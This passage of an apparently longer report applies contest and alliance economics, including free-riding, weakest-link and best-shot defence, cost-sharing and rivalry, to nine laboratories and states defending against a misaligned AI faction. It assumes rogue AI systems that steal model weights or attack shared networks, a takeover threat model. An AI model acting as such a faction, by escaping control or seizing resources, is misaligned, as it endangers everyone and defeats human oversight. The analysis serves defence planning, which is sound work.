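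In the earlier example, allies with stakes of 60, 30 and 10 faced an opponent with a stake of 100 and won 37.5% of the time, with only the largest ally contributing. If their efforts are moderately complementary (an elasticity of substitution of 2), all three contribute, though the largest still provides 78% of the effort. The coalition then fights like one player with a stake of 33, the average of the three, and wins only 25% of the time. It does worse because it now depends partly on the two smaller allies, who have little reason to contribute much.

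Kolmar and Rommeswinkel also show that a new member can help with a smaller stake when members' efforts are complementary. If efforts just add up, a fourth ally would improve this coalition's chances only if the ally's stake were above 60. With the moderate complementarity in the example, any stake above 33 would be enough.

Cheikbossian and Fayat seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that complementarity helps large groups. With enough of it, the larger group wins more often even if the cost of effort is linear and the prize is fully divisible. The two papers disagree because they measure group strength differently. At an elasticity of 2, nine people who each exert an effort of 1 have a strength of 81 in Cheikbossian and Fayat's formula, but only 9 in Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's. The first formula gives large groups a bonus for their numbers. That may suit South Korea's 2016 mass demonstrations,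 which Cheikbossian and Fayat mention, because the size of the crowd was itself a source of strength. Nine laboratories that pool their records of intrusions might likewise spot an attack that none would recognize alone, but it is hard to see why this should make their strength nine times the sum of their efforts.

### Rewarding effort and sharing its cost

Esteban and Ray assume that winners divide the private part of the prize equally, but groups might do better by giving more to members who worked harder. In the model of *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, each group chooses in advance how much of the private part to divide equally and how much to divide according to effort. The larger group is then more likely to win as long as the prize has some public part and marginal costs rise, no matter how steeply. This result depends on members trusting the rule. If they expect to compete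 with each other for the private part after winning, the larger group may again be less likely to win.

Rewarding members according to effort does not help when the prize is survival, which cannot be divided, but allies can still share costs. Nitzan and Ueda (2016), in *Selective Incentives and Intra-Group Heterogeneity in Collective Contests*, show that members with equal stakes will choose to share all their costs and will then act as one player. They do so for the same reason as an alliance whose members share costs in proportion to what they gain.

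Unequal stakes make this arrangement less effective if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last and the same rule applies to everyone. Suppose three allies with stakes of 60, 30 and 10 face an opponent with a stake of 100, and all four have quadratic costs. Without cost-sharing, the allies win half the time. Under the best uniform rule, they pool 81% of their costs and win 60% of the time, compared with 63% if one decision-maker directed them. The ally with the largest stake still contributes 60% of the effort, although dividing the effort equally would produce the same total at 28% lower cost.

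Refunding each ally at a different rate could close the gap. Nitzan and Ueda's formula implies refunds of 60%, 105% and 135% of each ally's costs, paid from a fund to which all three contribute equally. The smallest ally would get the highest rate because it has the least reason to work. Nitzan and Ueda doubt that many groups could operate such a rule, because it is hard to observe what winning is worth to each member and politically awkward to treat members differently. Allies would also have a reason to understate their stakes.

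### A divided coalition against a single commander

Esteban and Ray's theorem compares groups whose members all decide separately. Free-riding weakens both large and small groups, and the theorem shows when greater numbers outweigh it. A unified opponent has no free-riding, so a coalition may beat every smaller group whose members also decide separately and still do badly against a unified opponent.

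A short calculation, done for this report rather than taken from a published paper, shows the size of this disadvantage. It uses two conditions from Nitzan and Ueda, one for members who contribute voluntarily and one for a group that a leader controls completely. Suppose a coalition has n members, each with a stake of v and one unit of capacity, such as a team of security engineers. The adversary has m similar units under one command and a stake of V. For every unit on either side, an effort of a has a marginal cost of a^α. Let X be the coalition's total effort and Y the adversary's.

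Each member of the coalition adds effort until

v · Y / (X + Y)² = (X/n)^α

The commander spreads the work evenly over the m units, since this is the cheapest way to do it, and stops when

V · X / (X + Y)² = (Y/m)^α

Dividing the first condition by the second and rearranging gives the ratio of the two sides' efforts:

X/Y = (v/V)^(1/(1+α)) · (n/m)^(α/(1+α))

If the coalition united, its decision-maker would weigh the combined stake, nv, instead of v, and its effort relative to the opponent's would be n^(1/(1+α)) times as large. For nine members, this factor is 9 if costs are linear, 3 if they are quadratic and 1.7 if α is 3.

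The table shows the coalition's chance of winning when nine allies face a faction with one unit of capacity.

| Cost of effort | Each ally's stake equals the faction's: divided | Each ally's stake equals the faction's: united | Each ally's stake is a ninth of the faction's: divided | Each ally's stake is a ninth of the faction's: united |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (α = 0) | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
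| Quadratic (α = 1) | 75% | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| Steeper (α = 3) | 84% | 90% | 75% | 84% |

The figures for the divided coalition match those from Cheikbossian and Fayat's formula for a group of nine against a group of one. When each ally has as much at stake as the faction, a united coalition wins 90% of the time whatever the costs. Disunity lowers the coalition's chance of winning by 40 percentage points if costs are linear, but by only 6 points if α is 3.

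Steeply rising costs also let a divided coalition win with much smaller stakes. It is more likely to win than lose when v/V exceeds (m/n)^α. With linear costs, each of the nine would need a stake larger than the faction's. With quadratic costs, anything above a ninth of the faction's stake is enough, and if α is 3, anything above 1/729 of it is enough.

Partial unity also helps. Suppose the nine allies, each with as much at stake as the faction, form three blocs of three, each under a single commander. The coalition's chance of winning rises from 50% to 75% if costs are linear, and from 75% to 84% if they are quadratic. Free-riding depends on the number of separate decision-makers, which a coalition can reduce without losing any resources.

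Dasgupta and Guha Neogi (2017), in *Between-Group Contests over Group-Specific Public Goods with Within-Group Fragmentation*, analysed a similar problem and noted that earlier work on group size had neglected such internal divisions. In their model, two communities with equal populations compete over how to divide a public good, for instance over how far the law should follow religious or secular rules. Each community consists of factions that coordinate internally but not with one another. The community with more factions gets the smaller share. If one community has six equal factions and the other has two, the more divided community gets about a quarter of the good when the harm from losing part of it is roughly proportional to the amount lost, and 37% when the harm grows with the square of that amount.

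Dasgupta and Guha Neogi also found that fragmenting can make a community better off, even though it gets less of the public good, because its members put less effort into the conflict and more into production. The losers would not benefit from this in a conflict they did not survive.

These results may explain the appeal of "divide and conquer" better than a comparison of large and small groups does. A ruler who splits one opponent into nine factions leaves their total resources unchanged but gives each faction a reason to let the other eight fight.

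### Flat and steep costs in AI defence

Where nine aligned laboratories and states would fall in the table depends on what they need for their defence. Esteban and Ray point out that a group that can borrow without limit pays the same interest on the last dollar as on the first, so its marginal cost is flat. Marginal cost rises if lenders impose limits or if members give time instead of money.

Rented computing power is the clearest case of a flat cost. A laboratory with good credit that rents chips to search its networks for rogue systems pays about the same for the thousandth hour as for the first, at least until the coalition's demand pushes up the price. Skilled staff, by contrast, get harder to spare as more are needed. A laboratory with twenty security engineers can first take them off routine work, but after that it has to take them off projects it badly needs, and it cannot quickly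 hire and vet twenty more.

Fixed capacity is the extreme case of a steep cost. If each ally has a set number of engineers and machines that it can use cheaply but cannot expand, it will use nearly all of them, even if its stake is modest. As α grows without limit, the divided coalition's chance of winning approaches the united coalition's 90%.

Esteban and Ray expect marginal costs to rise less for rich groups, which can borrow more easily and contribute money instead of time. Disunity would then do the most damage among the best-funded laboratories and states. Automation could have a similar effect. If AI systems take over the work of security engineers, an ally can buy more of that work by renting more chips. Defence would become cheaper, but marginal costs would also rise less. If costs had been quadratic before, the disunity factor for nine allies would move from 3 towards 9.

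Costs also depend on how much time the allies have. In a sudden attack they must use the staff and machines they already have, so costs rise steeply with effort and free-riding matters less. Over several years they can train engineers and build data centres, so costs rise much more gradually. The temptation to free-ride would therefore be strongest during the years of preparation, when the allies decide how much capacity they will have in a crisis.

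## When defence depends on the weakest or the best contributor

How allies' efforts combine can matter as much as what those efforts cost. In most of the contests discussed so far, only total effort counted, so a unit of effort was worth the same whichever ally supplied it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules for public goods. Under the weakest-link rule, a group gets only as much of the good as its lowest contributor provides. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its highest contributor provides, and smaller contributions add nothing.

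The nine laboratories and states would probably need defences of all three kinds. If they pool computing time to search the internet for copies of a rogue system, an hour from any member is about as useful as an hour from any other, so their contributions add up. If they share a network, an intruder who gets in through the worst-protected member can reach the others, so they are all only as safe as that member. If they all run the same flawed software, one working patch protects everyone, and a second, worse patch adds nothing.

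In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied the rules to computer security and illustrated them with the defences of a city. The city's safety may depend on the total work of a wall's builders, on the wall's height at its lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one. In Varian's model, each member weighs the value it places on a working system against its cost of effort. The member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost determines the system's reliability when efforts add up, and the member with the lowest ratio determines it under the weakest-link rule.

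Hirshleifer found that groups fall less far short of the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule than when their efforts add up, and further short under the best-shot rule. But a defence can be weak even when the shortfall is small, as the three allies from the earlier examples show. The figures for them below are new calculations from the published models.

### The least committed ally sets the level

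Suppose again that allies with stakes of 60, 30 and 10 face a unified adversary with a stake of 100 under the lottery rule, but that the coalition's strength now equals the lowest of the three efforts. No ally wants to spend more than the others, because the excess would be wasted, and none free-rides, because the others cannot make up for its missing effort. The ally with a stake of 10 spends no more than 0.83, since anything beyond that would cost it more than it gained, and the other two match it. The opponent spends 8.3, and the coalition wins 9.1% of the time, compared with 37.5% when its strength is the sum of the efforts.

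In equilibrium, the three allies win at most 9.1% of the time, and they may win less often. If each expects the others to spend 0.25, it will spend 0.25 too, and the coalition will win 5% of the time. If each expects 0.01, the coalition will win 1% of the time. In both cases, no ally could gain by changing only its own effort. *Weakest-link contests with group-specific public good prizes* (Lee, 2012) shows that contests of this kind have many equilibria but only one that is coalition-proof, meaning that no set of members could gain by changing their efforts together. For the three allies, this is the equilibrium in which they win 9.1% of the time.

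To reach the best outcome, the allies mainly need to be sure of one another. Varian shows that acting in turn is enough, as long as each ally can see what the previous one did. The first can then choose the highest level of contribution that the least committed ally will accept, knowing that the rest will match it. Binding promises could also work. In the model of *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), a player who commits to matching the lowest contribution among the others can support the best outcome if the others have made similar conditional commitments.

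Although nobody free-rides, the allies still do worse than they would under one decision-maker. That decision-maker would weigh their combined stake of 100 against the three units of effort needed for each unit of strength. Each ally would then spend 6.25, and the coalition would win 25% of the time. The gap exists only because the stakes are unequal. If each ally had a third of the combined stake, they could reach 25% while deciding separately. Varian likewise finds that identical members can reach the ideal level of reliability however many there are. Nine allies with stakes of 100 each could get even odds against an opponent whose stake is also 100, and uniting would not improve those odds. But each ally would have to spend 25, or 225 in total, to match the opponent's 25.

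Some of the drop from 37.5% to 9.1% depends on how strength is measured. Three allies that each spend 1 have a strength of 3 when efforts add up, but a strength of 1 when only the lowest effort counts. If strength were three times the lowest effort, the smallest ally would still limit the coalition, but the coalition could win 23.1% of the time when divided and 50% when united.

The allies with more to lose therefore have a reason to help the smallest one pay. Lee found this incentive in a contest between two groups of two players. Suppose the largest ally, with a stake of 60, offers to cover half of the smallest ally's costs. The smallest ally is then willing to spend 2.8, the others match it, and the coalition's chance of winning rises to 16.7%. Even after the subsidy, the largest ally's expected gain rises from 4.6 to 5.8, and the other two also gain.

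The coalition could also exclude its weakest member. If the ally with a stake of 10 lost access to the shared network, the other two could win up to 23.1% of the time. Varian finds that when members' costs differ, adding members tends to make a system more reliable if reliability depends on total effort, and less reliable if it depends on the weakest member. This is because a larger group is more likely to include both someone unusually good at the work and someone unusually bad at it.

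### One ally acts for everyone

Under the best-shot rule, only the highest effort counts, so at most one ally contributes. Varian thought it obvious that this would be the ally with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, but Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta proved in *Top guns may not fire* (2013) that it can be a different one.

If the ally with the largest stake, 60, acts, the result is the same as when efforts add up, and the coalition wins 37.5% of the time. In a second equilibrium, the middle ally spends 5.3, the ally with the largest stake spends nothing, and the coalition wins only 23.1% of the time.

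The largest ally does better by spending nothing. It then has a 23.1% chance of keeping 60, which is worth about 13.8. Against an opponent that spends 17.8, its best alternative is to spend 14.9. That would raise the chance of winning to 45.6%, worth 27.4, but subtracting the 14.9 leaves only 12.5. If efforts added up, it could add 9.6 to the middle ally's 5.3 and be left with a net 17.8. Under the best-shot rule, it has to supply the whole 14.9 itself because the middle ally's effort doesn't add to its own.

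The largest ally can therefore hold back here without making a commitment. When efforts add up, it would need to make one, and nobody would believe it. If the largest ally holds back, the middle ally's expected gain is 1.6, compared with 11.3 if the largest ally acted. Chowdhury and colleagues describe this as exploitation of the small by the great, the reverse of Olson's claim. This exploitation could help explain why the strongest members join such coalitions.

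In the lottery model, an ally with a larger stake can leave the work to one with a smaller stake if the larger stake is no more than

(1 + √p)²

times the smaller, where p is the coalition's chance of winning when the ally with the smaller stake acts. For the middle ally the limit is 2.19 times its stake, or about 66. The smallest ally could not play the same role, because the other two both have too much at stake to rely on it. As p approaches zero, the limit falls to 1. Against a very strong opponent, then, the ally with the most at stake will act unless another has almost as much to lose. Against a very weak one, it might leave the work to an ally with just over a quarter of its stake.

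The theory does not determine which equilibrium the allies will reach. *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011) reports an experiment in which the members with the highest stakes contributed most of the effort. That is reassuring, but it would help less among laboratories with similar stakes, since none would stand out as the one to act.

Allies that cannot agree on who will act may all hold back or may duplicate each other's work. Suppose that any one of nine laboratories could write a patch for a fifth of what the patch is worth to it. If they cannot consult and each acts with the same probability, in equilibrium there is a 16% chance that nobody writes the patch and a 51% chance that two or more do. With two laboratories, the chance of no patch would be only 4%.

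In some contests, the side with the single highest effort is certain to win. Barbieri, Malueg and Topolyan (2013), in *The Best-Shot All-Pay (Group) Auction with Complete Information*, found equilibria of such contests in which several members of a team are active and choose their efforts at random. When two teams compete for a prize worth 100 to each member, each team's total effort averages 50 if it has one active member. With three active members on each side, the average falls to 30, and part of that duplicates a teammate's work. In such equilibria, the team with more active members is less likely to win, as in Olson's group-size paradox.

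Sharing information within the group helps. In *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2026), members first decide whether to take part and then how much to invest. If they learn which teammates have joined and how much winning is worth to them, the member with the highest stake knows it has to act, and total investment rises. Laboratories could do this fairly easily by telling each other who is working on which countermeasure. Some duplication would still be worthwhile, because nobody can be sure in advance which attempt will work.

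### When the attacker needs only one opening

An attacker often needs to succeed only once, so the defenders must stop every attack. In a system of linked software, for example, one infected program can expose the rest, and virus writers need only one virus to get through. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models this as a contest between a group of defenders under the weakest-link rule and a group of attackers under the best-shot rule. In the model, all the defenders exert the same effort, and all but one of the attackers free-ride.

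Division among the attackers can therefore help the defence. Suppose the three allies face two separate factions, with stakes of 100 and 60, and either could break in. In one equilibrium, only the faction with the smaller stake attacks, which a unified adversary would not allow. The allies' best chance of winning then rises from 9.1% to 14.3%.

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses a contest between a defender who must hold all of several points and an attacker who needs to take only one. The two sides fight a separate lottery contest at each point. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010) gives the equilibrium formulas, which yield the following chances that the defender holds every point.

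| Points to hold | Defender's stake equals the attacker's | Defender's stake is nine times the attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 4 | 11% | 66% |
| 9 | 4% | 39% |
| 20 | 2% | 17% |

With nine points and nine times the attacker's stake, the defender holds each point 90% of the time but all nine only 39% of the time. If there are enough points relative to its stake, the defender sometimes gives up and spends nothing, and its expected payoff falls to zero. With nine points and equal stakes, it gives up seven times out of eight. These figures assume a united defender, so free-riding does not cause the disadvantage.

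Dividing the defence among allies makes it much less likely that every point holds. Suppose that nine allies each guard one point, and that each ally and the attacker have a stake of 100. If a single commander ran the defence, all nine points would hold 39% of the time, as in the table. When each ally decides alone, there is an equilibrium in which each spends as much on its own point as the attacker spends there. Each point then holds half the time, and all nine hold 0.2% of the time.

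This seems to contradict the result that identical allies lose nothing by deciding separately. Under the strict weakest-link rule, an ally that does more than the others helps nobody, so it has no benefit to others to overlook. In Clark and Konrad's setting, any point might fall, and an ally that strengthens its own point improves everyone's chances even if the other points stay as they are. Each of the nine ignores the benefit to the other eight. Clark and Konrad's model seems closer to a group of laboratories whose networks an attacker can probe one by one. If so, the absence of free-riding in weakest-link models gives little reason to expect that these laboratories won't free-ride.

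A defender can partly choose how many points must hold. In *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson (2010) let the defender keep backups, so that the attacker must take every copy of an item to disable it. In their model, the side with the greater force at a point is certain to take it. An item with k copies adds 1/k to the defender's exposure, so an item without a backup adds 1. Suppose a united defender with a stake of 900 must protect nine items from an attacker with a stake of 100. The defender's expected payoff is zero without backups and 450 with two copies of each item.

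Backups protect against sabotage, as when a faction tries to shut down power supplies or monitoring systems, but not against theft. A second copy of a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, gives a thief another place to steal them from.

Separate defenders can also spend too much. If the attacker will strike only the weakest target, and the others escape harm, each defender wants to be better protected than its neighbour. *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent* models the resulting arms race, which uses up most of the value of what the defenders are protecting. In the model, defenders who form an alliance spend less and are better off, even though a successful attack becomes more likely. This might describe ordinary extortion of AI firms, but not an attack by a faction whose first success would endanger everyone.

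### Who should pay for which defence

Few real defences follow one rule exactly. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) discusses intermediate cases, weaker-link and better-shot goods, in which the lowest or highest contribution, respectively, counts most but the others still matter. The control of computer viruses is one of its examples. It is still possible to judge which contribution matters most for a given defence against misaligned AI, and that affects who should pay for it.

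The success of a search for rogue systems comes closest to depending on the allies' total effort when they look in different places, so the remedy is again to share the cost in proportion to what each stands to lose. Varian would make the member that can prevent a failure at the lowest cost legally liable for it. That member may not be the one with the most at stake, in which case voluntary provision gives the work to the wrong member. Monitoring also depends more on the weakest contributor if a faction can hide with any member that doesn't take part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that incident reporting and information exchange work only if they cover the actors and activities that matter.

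Securing model weights and shared networks is mostly a weakest-link problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that one company's strong security gives limited protection if its competitors deploy vulnerable systems. The best-funded laboratories and states should therefore expect to pay for other members' security as well as their own, or to cut off members that remain insecure. Cutting off a member works only if the others do not depend on it and a faction would gain little by capturing it.

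A minimum standard for every member would help the allies settle on a high level of care instead of a low one. Varian shows that making one party compensate the others for any failure does not work under the weakest-link rule, because those who expect full compensation have no reason to protect themselves. A negligence rule, which sets a level of care and makes members pay only if they fall below it, does work. But no court could collect damages after a misaligned faction had won, so the allies would have to enforce the standard by inspection beforehand.

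Inventing a countermeasure is closest to a best shot. The coalition should choose the one or two members most likely to succeed at the lowest cost, and the rest should reimburse them. A great power might do the work without being reimbursed. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some states may have enough resources and enough to gain to provide AI safety regardless of what others contribute. It also warns that great powers acting separately could worsen racing between them.

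After someone invents a countermeasure, every member still has to install it, which is again a weakest-link problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives for developers to adopt good practices. A coalition that pays only for research could develop an excellent patch that several members never apply. Part of the money should go to the members least able or least willing to install it, even if they contributed nothing to its development.

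## Allies who are also rivals

A laboratory that helps to defeat a misaligned faction may later have to compete with the other laboratories for customers, chips and political influence. Allies in this position have reason to hold back, both because they can hope that the others will do the work needed to win and because they expect to lose part of their gains to these rivals afterwards.

### The alliance formation puzzle

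Suppose three players compete for a prize worth 100 under the lottery rule, and two of them consider joining forces against the third. *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) compares allies who would split the prize equally with allies who would fight over it. If they split it, beating the opponent is worth 50 to each ally, while winning is worth 100 to the opponent. If they fight over it in another lottery contest, each spends 25 for an even chance of winning 100, so beating the opponent is worth only 25 to each ally.

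| Arrangement | Chance that one of the two gets the prize | Expected gain of each of the two | Opponent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fight separately | 67% | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Two ally and split the prize | 33% | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| Two ally, then fight over the prize | 20% | 3.0 | 64.0 |

If the allies will split the prize peacefully, they do no better than they would by fighting separately, while the opponent's gain quadruples. If they will fight each other over the prize, each can expect almost three-quarters less than it could have alone. Economists call this the alliance formation puzzle, because it is hard to see why anyone would join such an alliance. In Ke and colleagues' own experiment, participants free-rode far less than the model predicts.

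The puzzle remains even if nobody free-rides. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010) considers players whose strength is fixed. Three equally strong players each win a third of the time. If two of them ally, they beat the remaining player two-thirds of the time, but then fight each other with even chances, so each still wins a third of the time overall.

In *Olson vs. Coase*, Esteban and Sákovics (2002) let the players choose their efforts and assume that effort gets harder as a player provides more. Two players agree only to postpone fighting each other until they have beaten the third, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. Esteban and Sákovics found numerically that no distribution of strength lets both partners gain from the alliance. When all three players are equally strong, the alliance lowers each partner's expected payoff from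 22% of the prize's value to 15%, and raises the outsider's from 22% to 41%.

Esteban and Sákovics find that similar aims reduce the loss from an alliance but do not turn it into a gain, even though each partner would be fairly content to see the other win. Their formulas imply that if each partner values the other's victory half as much as its own, the alliance lowers a partner's payoff from 39% to 33%. The loss disappears only when the partners no longer care which of them wins.

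In these models, the third player is one more rival for the same prize. A misaligned faction, however, would threaten the laboratories whether or not they formed an alliance, and defeating it would also bring them a benefit they need not divide. The effect of a quarrel over the spoils depends on how large the spoils are relative to that shared benefit. Suppose nine allies face a faction with a stake of 100. If the allies can gain only a prize of 100 that they will fight over, each expects to keep 1.2 and the coalition wins about 1% of the time. If each ally also has 100 at stake in its own survival, the coalition wins 50% of the time, compared with 53% if the allies would divide the prize peacefully.

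### Why rivals might join forces anyway

Members can gain from an alliance if they are stronger together than the sum of their separate strengths. Bloch gives an example with three players whose resources are 6, 5 and 2, and in which a side's strength is the square of its resources. If each fights alone, they win 55%, 38% and 6% of the time. If the two weaker players combine their resources, the strongest wins only 42% of the time. When the partners win, they fight each other for the prize, and overall the middle player ends up with it 50% of the time and the weakest 8%. The players in this example cannot choose how hard to fight. Esteban and Sákovics warn that when players can choose, free-riding may cancel the advantage of an alliance.

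Another answer is that budgets are limited. Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, show that budget limits of an intermediate size can make an alliance worthwhile. In the version Bloch describes, the side that spends more is certain to win. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and the strongest player can spend at most 30 in each fight and the other two at most 20 each. If the weaker players fight separately, they expect to gain nothing, because the strongest can outspend either of them. If they form an alliance, they can spend just over 30 between them and be sure of winning. They then spend 20 each fighting over the prize, and each still gains 15 on average.

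The limits help because they restrict how much the partners can waste fighting each other. If the weaker players could spend only 10 each, they could not outspend the strongest even together. If the limits were 60 for the strongest player and 40 for each of the others, beating the strongest and then fighting over the prize would cost 140, more than the prize is worth. The model assumes that the partners set their effort jointly, so it does not solve the free-rider problem.

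Rivals may help each other without wanting the same thing. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) examines two players who fight a common opponent on separate fronts, each caring only about its own front. A gift from one to the other can benefit both, because the opponent responds by moving forces from the giver's front to the receiver's.

Suppose the opponent has 100 units of force, the richer player 150 and the poorer player 10, and the two fronts are equally valuable. On each front, both sides spread their forces unpredictably over many battles, and the larger force wins each battle. In the standard solution, the opponent sends 61 units against the richer player, which holds 80% of its front, while the poorer one holds 13%. If the richer player gives the poorer one 10 units, the opponent sends only 47 against the richer player, which then holds 83% of its front, while the poorer one holds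 19%.

*Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2024) studies gifts that lose some of their value in transfer. In this example, both players would still gain if half of the gift were lost. A well-funded laboratory might therefore lend security engineers to a weaker competitor for purely selfish reasons, as long as the attacker sees the loan and can redirect its effort.

### Who would stay in the coalition

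Whether rivals stay together depends on what they expect to happen if one leaves. *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests* (Sánchez-Pagés, 2007) models groups whose members pool their efforts but must divide or compete for what they win. If the remaining members would stay together after a departure, no group is stable and everyone fights alone. Larger groups can last if a departure would break up the group and the rivalry over the prize is not too strong.

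Suppose nine players ally against a tenth and would split a prize of 100 equally if they won. With linear costs, each ally expects a gain of 1. If one left and the other eight stayed together, the eight would stop fighting because each would have too little to win against two determined opponents, and the one that left would expect a gain of 25. If its departure broke up the alliance instead, all ten would fight separately and it would again expect a gain of 1.

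The temptation to leave disappears if every member of the winning group gets the full value of the prize. If that value is 100, each of the nine members expects to gain about 47, while one that left to fight for itself would expect only 11. This suggests that a coalition of laboratories would become less stable as its members' main concern shifted from survival to who would dominate the market afterwards.

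### Paying members by effort

Nitzan (1991), in *Collective Rent Dissipation*, compared contests in which groups share their winnings by different rules. The rule now named after him divides a fraction α of the prize equally and the rest according to effort. In a group of n members whose efforts add up to X, a member that provides effort x receives the share

α/n + (1 − α) · x/X

If α is 1, everyone gets the same share and has a strong reason to free-ride. If α is 0, a member that does nothing gets nothing.

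The table applies the rule to nine allies that face a single opponent with linear costs. The prize is worth 100 in total, and the allies can divide it completely. Their net value is what they expect to win together minus what they spend.

| How the allies divide the prize | Their total effort | Opponent's effort | Chance of winning | Net value to the allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (α = 1) | 1 | 9 | 10% | 9 |
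| Half equally, half by effort (α = ½) | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| By effort (α = 0) | 81 | 9 | 90% | 9 |

Under the mixed rule, the coalition spends 25, the same amount a single decision-maker in charge of it would spend. When the allies divide the whole prize according to effort, they spend more than three times as much. Each ally works harder partly to take a larger share from the other eight, but the others also work harder, which cancels much of the gain. The coalition wins nine times out of ten, but the effort uses up so much of the prize's value that the allies are no better off than when almost nobody fought.

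*Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* gives a formula for the best mixture when the other side cannot observe the rule. If the prize is fully divisible and its value to each member is proportional to that member's share, the fraction to divide by effort equals Nitzan and Ueda's expression for the group's chance of losing. A group that expects to win half the time should divide half the prize by effort, while one that expects to win 90% of the time should divide a tenth that way, because it has little to gain from working harder.

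Competition between groups can push them to adopt rules that harm everyone. Suppose that two groups of two compete for a prize of 100. If both groups plan to divide the prize equally among their members, each member expects a gain of 18.75. If one group switches to dividing it by effort, its members expect 25 and the other group gives up. If both switch, everyone expects only 6.25. Bloch describes this kind of choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each group does better by switching, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither switched.

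### When rivalry strengthens the common defence

Rivalry can also make allies contribute more, as Olson and Zeckhauser suggested when they noted that distrustful allies keep larger forces. Niou and Zeigler, in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, model this with three players that divide their resources between fighting and production. Two of them ally, but the alliance may collapse, leaving all three to fight separately. Each ally is protected by its own forces whether or not the alliance holds.

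With equal resources, the allies beat the third player 44% of the time if they are certain to stay together, and 56% of the time if there is an even chance they will split. The second figure counts a victory by either ally. A small risk of collapse can leave the allies better off because it reduces free-riding, but the gain is little more than 1% in this example, according to Niou and Zeigler's formulas.

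Rivalry also shifts the burden toward the weaker ally. In another of their examples, one ally has 46% of all resources and the other 29%. If the alliance is certain to hold, the stronger ally spends 37% of its resources on fighting and the weaker only about 1%. If the alliance has an even chance of collapsing, the stronger spends 35% and the weaker 45%, because the weaker has more to fear from its partner. This reverses what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small, in which the larger ally bears a disproportionate share of the burden.

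The result depends on forces that an ally can use against either enemy. In *Collective Action and Intra-group Conflict with Fixed Budgets*, Konrad and Morath (2021) assume instead that whatever an ally spends on the common fight is gone when the allies turn on each other, which leads them to a less hopeful conclusion. In their model, two allies each have a budget that the other cannot observe. The allies must together spend a certain amount to win a prize, which then goes to the one with more left over.

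Suppose that two allies need 20 units to win and that each ally's budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, an ally contributes the full 20 only if it has at least 40. An ally with 30 could contribute 20, but it prefers to keep its budget and hope that its partner will contribute and be weakened. The allies fail 16% of the time, although their combined budgets are too small only 2% of the time. In another equilibrium, each contributes 10 if it can, and they fail 19% of the time. Rivals can therefore still cooperate, but their rivalry causes failures that they had the resources to avoid.

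### Rivalry between laboratories and states

Competition among laboratories and among states can help against a misaligned faction, depending on what the rivals buy. A laboratory that guards its model weights against a competitor's spies also makes them harder for a rogue system to steal. A state that protects its power grid from a hostile neighbour also protects it from the faction. Computing power is less certain to help, because a laboratory that buys chips to train better products can later use them to search for rogue systems only if it is willing to delay those products.

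Other spending serves only the rivalry. Advertising does nothing for the common defence, and a laboratory that hires a competitor's security engineers doesn't increase the number working for the coalition. An attack on an ally's data centre makes the coalition weaker. Racing to release a more capable system could be worse still if it leaves less time to check that it is aligned.

Even useful private spending may replace effort that the allies would have made anyway. With linear costs, nine allies, each with a stake of 100, spend 25 in total against a faction whose stake is also 100, and win half the time. Suppose each ally also spends 10 on protection from the others. If a tenth of this protection works against the faction, it supplies 9 units of common defence, so the allies add only 16 more and their chance of winning stays at 50%. If half of it works against the faction, it supplies 45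 units, more than they would have chosen to provide, and their chance rises to 67%.

Competition over the spoils could help more if each ally's share depended on its contribution to the common defence. Suppose each of the nine has 100 at stake in survival, and victory also brings the group 100 in government contracts. The allies win 53% of the time if they share the contracts equally, but 95% of the time if governments promise the contracts in proportion to each ally's work against the faction. Each ally also expects a net gain of 95 instead of 55, because the allies' greater effort leads the faction to reduce its own from 25 to 5.

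Such a promise would work only if the laboratories believed governments would keep it after the danger had passed. Governments would also have to measure how useful the work was, or laboratories would compete to produce whatever looked most like defence.

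## Laboratory contests between teams and single players

The models so far assume that each ally does whatever is best for itself. Economists have tested that assumption by paying volunteers to compete in teams, and the volunteers usually give their team much more than the models predict. In the experiment closest to a coalition facing a unified adversary, four people competed against one. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues ran it at the University of Nottingham and reported it in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (2010). The details below come from their 2007 working paper.

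### Four people against one

In each round, every participant received 1,000 points, decided how many to spend on contest tokens, and kept the rest. A lottery wheel then determined the winning side, and each side's chance of winning equaled its share of all the tokens bought. Every member of the winning side received 1,000 points, including members who had bought nothing, so the prize was a public good within the team.

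The same people played with and against one another for 20 rounds. After each round, they learned how much each teammate had given and how much the other side had spent in total. They could not talk and did not know who the others were.

Abbink and colleagues compared single players facing each other (14 pairs), teams of four facing a single player (11 pairings) and teams of four facing each other (8 pairings). Each person has a stake of 1,000 points, so if players are selfish, each side should spend a quarter of that, or 250 points, however many members it has. In a fourth version, team-mates could also punish one another, which raised spending considerably.

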